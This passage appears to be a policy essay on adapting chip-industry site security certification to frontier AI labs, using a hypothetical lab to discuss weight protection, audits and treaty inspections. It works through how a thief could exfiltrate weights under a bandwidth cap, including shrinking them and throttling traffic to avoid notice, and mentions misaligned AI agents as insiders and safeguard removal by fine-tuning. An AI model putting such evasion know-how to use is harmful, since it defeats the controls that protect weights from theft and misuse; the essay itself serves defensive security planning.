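| No connection from outside to the network that holds critical material | Ireland | In conflict with serving customers, if taken literally |

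For the two-person rule to work, an evaluator must interpret what counts as "access" to the weights. A training run reads and rewrites the weights constantly for weeks with nobody in the room, so Larkfield could not train anything if each of those operations counted. A sensible evaluator would apply the rule to human actions that could copy, move, alter or expose the weights, such as exporting a file, changing the code on the training machines or entering the hall.

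The Joint Interpretation Library defines a connection as remote if it comes from outside both the protected network and the protected premises. The Munich office could count as inside if Larkfield secured it like the data centre, linked the two by an encrypted line, and ensured that no single person could open a channel in either direction. But that would turn an ordinary office into a high-security area. It would be cheaper to let Munich researchers start experiments and read results without being able to view or copy the weights, which is close to the division that Thiergart and colleagues propose.

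Critical information may not go to employees' homes at all, and engineers working at home may not manage firewalls, user accounts or access rights. If the Irish service failed at three in the morning because of a firewall setting, the engineer on call would not be allowed to fix it from home, so Larkfield would have to pay for a night shift.

### Serving customers from a rented building

The service in Ireland conflicts most with the rules, because every customer's question comes from outside the premises and reaches a machine that holds decrypted weights. Read literally, the definition of remote access covers that connection. Version 3.1 does not permit remote access to a network with critical material, so an evaluator who insisted on the literal reading would close the service.

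The Joint Interpretation Library also allows data to enter and leave a secured network through a secure mechanism with authorised accounts. Larkfield could reasonably argue that its customer interface is such a mechanism, since customers send and receive text but cannot give commands to the machine. The strength of this argument depends on the software behind the interface, so the Kraków contractor's code becomes part of the site's defences and the evaluators have to examine it closely.

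The rule on supervising outsiders also applies to the provider's own technicians, so Larkfield would need either its own locked area with escorts or a provider whose technicians had been through equivalent checks. Version 3.1 also makes a developer responsible for all the resources it uses, whoever owns them, so a contract with the provider would not be enough.

The European requirements have no timed test for a purely logical barrier, but a limit on outgoing data would let evaluators use one. Suppose 20,000 customers are reading answers at once, each receiving 200 bytes a second. Larkfield needs four megabytes a second to serve them and sets the limit there. A thief who used the whole capacity would need 500,000 seconds, nearly six days, to send out two terabytes.

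Larkfield's security team therefore has to notice and react in less than six days, and probably in much less. A thief who first shrank the weights to a quarter of their size by reducing their precision would need about 35 hours. Under version 3.1, somebody is expected to check administrators' logs at least once a month, which would be far too late in either case. A thief could also use only a tenth of the capacity. The theft would then take almost two months, but the extra traffic might be mistaken for a busy season.

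### What site certification would add

The written boundary may be the most useful thing a lab could take from the procedure. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards do not define weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training) and training runs as critical data. Frontier labs and data centre operators therefore either treat their infrastructure as ordinary or improvise controls with no consistent basis for assurance. A site security target would require Larkfield to commit to a list of places and threats that an evaluator could check, though it would not settle which controls are right.

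Larkfield could still choose what the certificate covers. It might certify the Swedish data centre, which is easy to protect, and leave out the Munich office. Anyone who took that certificate to cover all of Larkfield would be making what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an abstraction error, which is applying a verdict on one component to the whole organisation. A chip maker can also leave out a building, but that building comes up again when evaluators examine the chip. Larkfield's model has no later evaluation, so the gap would remain.

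The remedy is to require certification of every site that holds a copy of the weights. Signatories of the EU's code of practice already have to keep a register of every device that holds one. A regulator or a large customer could accept only certificates that together cover every address in that register. The rule would be easy to state, although it assumes that the lab keeps the register honestly.

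A visit can test the register, within limits. Suppose the Munich office has 400 workstations and 20 of them hold forgotten copies of the weights. Evaluators who search 30 at random have about an 80% chance of finding at least one. If only one workstation holds a copy, their chance is 7.5%. Sampling is good at exposing careless habits, which are the main worry in a chip factory because a thief needs many sample chips. But a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so Larkfield would need automatic searches of every machine, and the evaluators would check on their visit that the searches work.

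Two-person access carries over better, and may work even better than it does in chip factories. In a factory, a guard or camera has to notice when one of the two people leaves. Larkfield could split the key that decrypts an export, so that the export can't be decrypted until both people approve. Thiergart and colleagues ask for the same principle at their highest level, with two authorisations for critical operations on the weights and two-person integrity in the zones where people handle protected information.

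The rule was written for people, though, and AI systems now do much of a lab's work. An AI agent with access to Larkfield's training machines has no references to check and fits none of the categories of team member in version 3.1, which are employees, contractors, consultants, students and third-party users. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider but left measures specific to that threat for a later revision. For now, evaluators could treat an agent as software, which may run only if the lab has approved it, and require two humans for any irreversible action involving the weights.

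Site certification would save the most money by letting labs reuse data-centre audits. A cloud provider that hosts several labs resembles a mask shop that serves many chip makers. One audit could cover the provider's fences, guards, technicians and visitor rules, and each lab's evaluators would then examine only that lab's machines and software. TrustCB's scheme accepts only sites that help make products for Common Criteria or EUCC evaluation, so somebody would have to write a scheme for AI.

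When several companies store their weights with the same provider, a mistake in the provider's audit would expose all of their weights at once. That risk would justify a stricter audit than any one of the companies would pay for.

Splicing checks whether certified sites fit together, including the handovers that a lab's separate audits would miss. Suppose the Swedish document says that weights leave encrypted and that Larkfield alone controls the keys in Ireland, while the Irish document says that customers may manage keys through the standard service run by the provider's administrators. Both sites could pass separate audits, but an evaluator who compared the documents would see that a handful of provider staff could decrypt the weights.

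Larkfield could use splicing without a certified product, because Common Criteria also allows certificates for composed sites. If the Kraków contractor claims resistance only to moderate attackers and writes the code that runs next to decrypted weights, Larkfield should not claim stronger resistance for the composed site.

### A life cycle without a delivery

The European requirements stop at delivery, after which a chip's security depends on its own protections. Larkfield's model is most at risk after training ends, when there are complete copies on hundreds or thousands of servers. A certificate that stopped at the end of training would cover the Swedish data centre but not the Irish one.

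The best reply is that Larkfield never delivers the weights. If the requirements apply until delivery, they therefore apply for as long as the model is in service. Only publishing the weights would count as delivery, and the EU's code of practice also ends its protection at that point. This reading is faithful to the text and explains why the draft includes an extended component for running the model.

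The drawback is that rules meant for a development office then govern a live commercial service, which produces the conflicts in Ireland. A lab that kept its best model for its own research would avoid most of these conflicts. Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to account for a growing share of a frontier model's value, so this may become common.

### Weights that cannot defend themselves

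A chip whose layout leaks loses some points on the attack-potential scale but keeps others, whereas stolen weights leave no protection to score. A thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. *Setting a high standard for frontier*, a proposal on the security of frontier models, cites a 2023 demonstration by Lermen and colleagues that further training can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2.

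So a moderately insecure site is survivable for a chip maker but not for an AI lab. The smartcard industry does, however, have an asset comparable to model weights in the secret keys held at personalisation centres, which protect nobody once a thief has copied them. The industry has inspected these centres for years, so inspection can be worthwhile even when the site is the only defence. But a leaked key is easier to remedy, because an operator can replace the affected SIM cards one customer at a time, while a developer cannot recall stolen weights.

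Larkfield could also encrypt the weights so that only certain processors can open them. In transit from Sweden to Ireland, the encrypted file would come close to the self-protecting chips that version 3.1 exempts from transport security. But the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model is running, and the AI chips now on sale do not guarantee that a physical attacker cannot get at them. Encryption would therefore reduce what the evaluators have to examine, but Larkfield would still need a physically secure building.

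### An attacker with a state behind it

The Joint Interpretation Library gives "an individual hacker or a criminal organization" as examples of deliberate attackers, whereas a frontier lab expects a foreign intelligence service. The site's operator writes its own list of threats, so Larkfield could include a state. It could also adopt extra measures as organisational policies. For instance, the physical security controls in version 3.1 do not cover the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, so Larkfield could adopt the shielded racks in the SL5 draft as a policy.

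Larkfield cannot claim resistance above "high", which is the top of the scale. A gang with a million dollars and an intelligence service with a billion might both count as high, and evaluators would need some other scale, such as RAND's, to tell them apart. Evaluators would also need to know how states attack. BSI and ANSSI are government agencies and may know a lot about this, but the commercial laboratories that make the site visits probably know less, and the agencies cannot share everything with them.

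Background checks have a similar limit. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of them, with only people in the top tier allowed into protected zones unescorted, and call this the closest a private company can come to a government clearance. They leave open whether it is strong enough. An accurate certificate for Larkfield would state resistance to criminals and insiders, and a body with the necessary knowledge would make a separate finding on state attackers. Without that finding, customers would probably read "high" as covering all attackers.

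### Certificates that outlive the threat

A site certificate commonly runs for about two years, and a leading lab may release several models in that time. Site certification was designed for a stream of changing products. Evaluators judge the procedures for handling weights, and the next model can go through the same procedures. Changes to the site are a bigger problem than new models, because a lab changes its software and settings all the time.

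The EU has a partial answer for products. Under the European Commission (2025) regulation that updated the EUCC, a change in the development environment can count as minor if it does not affect the existing assurance measures. Otherwise, evaluators may need to reassess only those measures. Under the same rule, Larkfield could repaint the data centre without a reassessment. If it moved the weights to a second cloud region, evaluators would need to assess only that region and the link to it.

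Attackers can also become more capable while the site stays the same. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two AI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted weakness. The attack-potential scale gives points for skill because experts are scarce. If a model can supply the skill, an attack that needed an expert when Larkfield got its certificate may need only a patient amateur a year later. The site's rating would then fall because the attack had become easier, as a chip's rating does when its layout leaks.

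Larkfield's walls, guards and hiring rules would be largely unaffected, which suggests giving the parts of a certificate different lifetimes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends something similar for audits in general, with thorough reviews of the things that change slowly, extra reviews after major events, and automatic monitoring of the rest. It also recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse when one of its assumptions fails. Larkfield's certification body could keep the two-year term for the buildings. Whenever a markedly stronger attack tool became available, it could require a fresh attempt to break into the networks with that tool.

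Certification bodies would have to decide what "markedly stronger" means, and every certified site would press them to decide slowly. Even so, issuing a certificate with that condition would be more honest than promising two years of resistance to attackers no one has yet encountered.

### When a rival does the inspecting

The site certificates for Asian chip plants show that companies in a sensitive industry will let foreign evaluators in. But the operator or another company had requested each certificate, the operator knew the scope and the date, and it would have lost little beyond money and time if it had failed.

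States might one day want to inspect each other's AI labs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that many ideal technical methods for verifying these agreements do not exist yet, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. If they are right, people who know how to inspect a site will be in demand.

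Suppose two rival powers agree that each will keep its most capable weights from third parties, and that each may inspect the other's labs. Larkfield's government has signed, so the company must accept inspections. The biggest change is in who the adversary may be. Site certification assumes the operator wants to be secure, and it defends against outsiders and dishonest staff. Under the treaty, the operator or its government may itself be cheating, and it would control the guards, logs and cameras.

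Larkfield can no longer choose the scope. A treaty inspector has to look for buildings that the operator left out, while a site evaluator has no such duty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers ways of finding undeclared data centres, including satellite and infrared images, supplier records and inspections of suspicious places. A well-hidden centre, for instance one under water, would be hard to find with these methods. The paper also suggests that inspectors verify a data centre's design, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, to check that the building has no hidden rooms for undeclared computers.

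Documents also lose much of their value in an imposed inspection. Larkfield's evaluators in Munich would start from its description of its own measures and look for gaps, but a treaty inspector has to consider that the description may be entirely false. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels, and only the top one would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company they examine. It describes the two highest levels as not yet feasible, so an imposed inspection would need a degree of confidence that nobody can currently provide even for a willing company.

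The inspected state will also worry about espionage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and intelligence. For AI, the paper suggests inspecting only the largest clusters and limiting each visit to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. Random choice protects trade secrets and also makes it harder for the site to stage what inspectors see.

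Such a check works for a limit on computing power, where the inspectors need to know what the machines are doing. It is less suitable for the security of weights, where the evidence is a list of weaknesses. A rival's intelligence service could use an audit report like those that European laboratories share to plan a theft of the weights. Inspectors from a rival power also have reason to find every fault but report only some of them.

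Keeping the evidence on the premises would help. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the parties agree beforehand on what the system will disclose, and confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even encrypted. The design depends on physical security, including access controls and guards, and a site certificate could be one way to show that these exist. But the treaty partners would have to supply some of the guards or seals themselves, because they are guarding against the facility's owner.

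*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* addresses the related risk that auditors who need a model's weights could leak them. It proposes secure reading rooms like those used in intelligence and nuclear work. Visitors hand in their phones, and the rooms block sound and electromagnetic signals. An inspector could read Larkfield's fault list in such a room and report only a verdict. The room would keep the inspector from carrying out documents or recordings, but the inspector would still remember what was on the list.

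### Whether another government would accept the certificate

No arrangement requires a foreign government to accept a site certificate for an AI lab, because the 2007 procedure is only guidance and the European understanding on audit reports concerns certified products. If BSI certified Larkfield's office in Munich, the American government could treat the certificate as useful evidence in a purchase or ignore it.

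The 2007 procedure's division of work between local authorities and a single splicing authority could work among allies. For Larkfield, the sites in Munich, Sweden, Ireland and Kraków could hold European certificates, and an American body could check the handovers between them. The American body would see each site's claims, its requirements for the other sites and the conditions the auditors attached. It would not need to tour every building or see a full list of its weaknesses.

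They would need to trust the European evaluators' judgement of state attackers, the subject on which governments are least willing to share what they know. One side might consider a site safe because it did not know about an attack method the other side was using. Allies could reduce this risk by sending one of their own specialists on a joint visit, as they presumably would for a military site.

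A rival government would have little reason to rely on BSI. It would want its own people in Sweden or, failing that, evaluators from a country that both sides trusted. A joint team could report only a pass or a fail, and keep the list of faults in a safe at the site until Larkfield had fixed them. The inspectors would still remember what they had seen, so Larkfield would have to fix the faults quickly or let each inspector see only part of the site.
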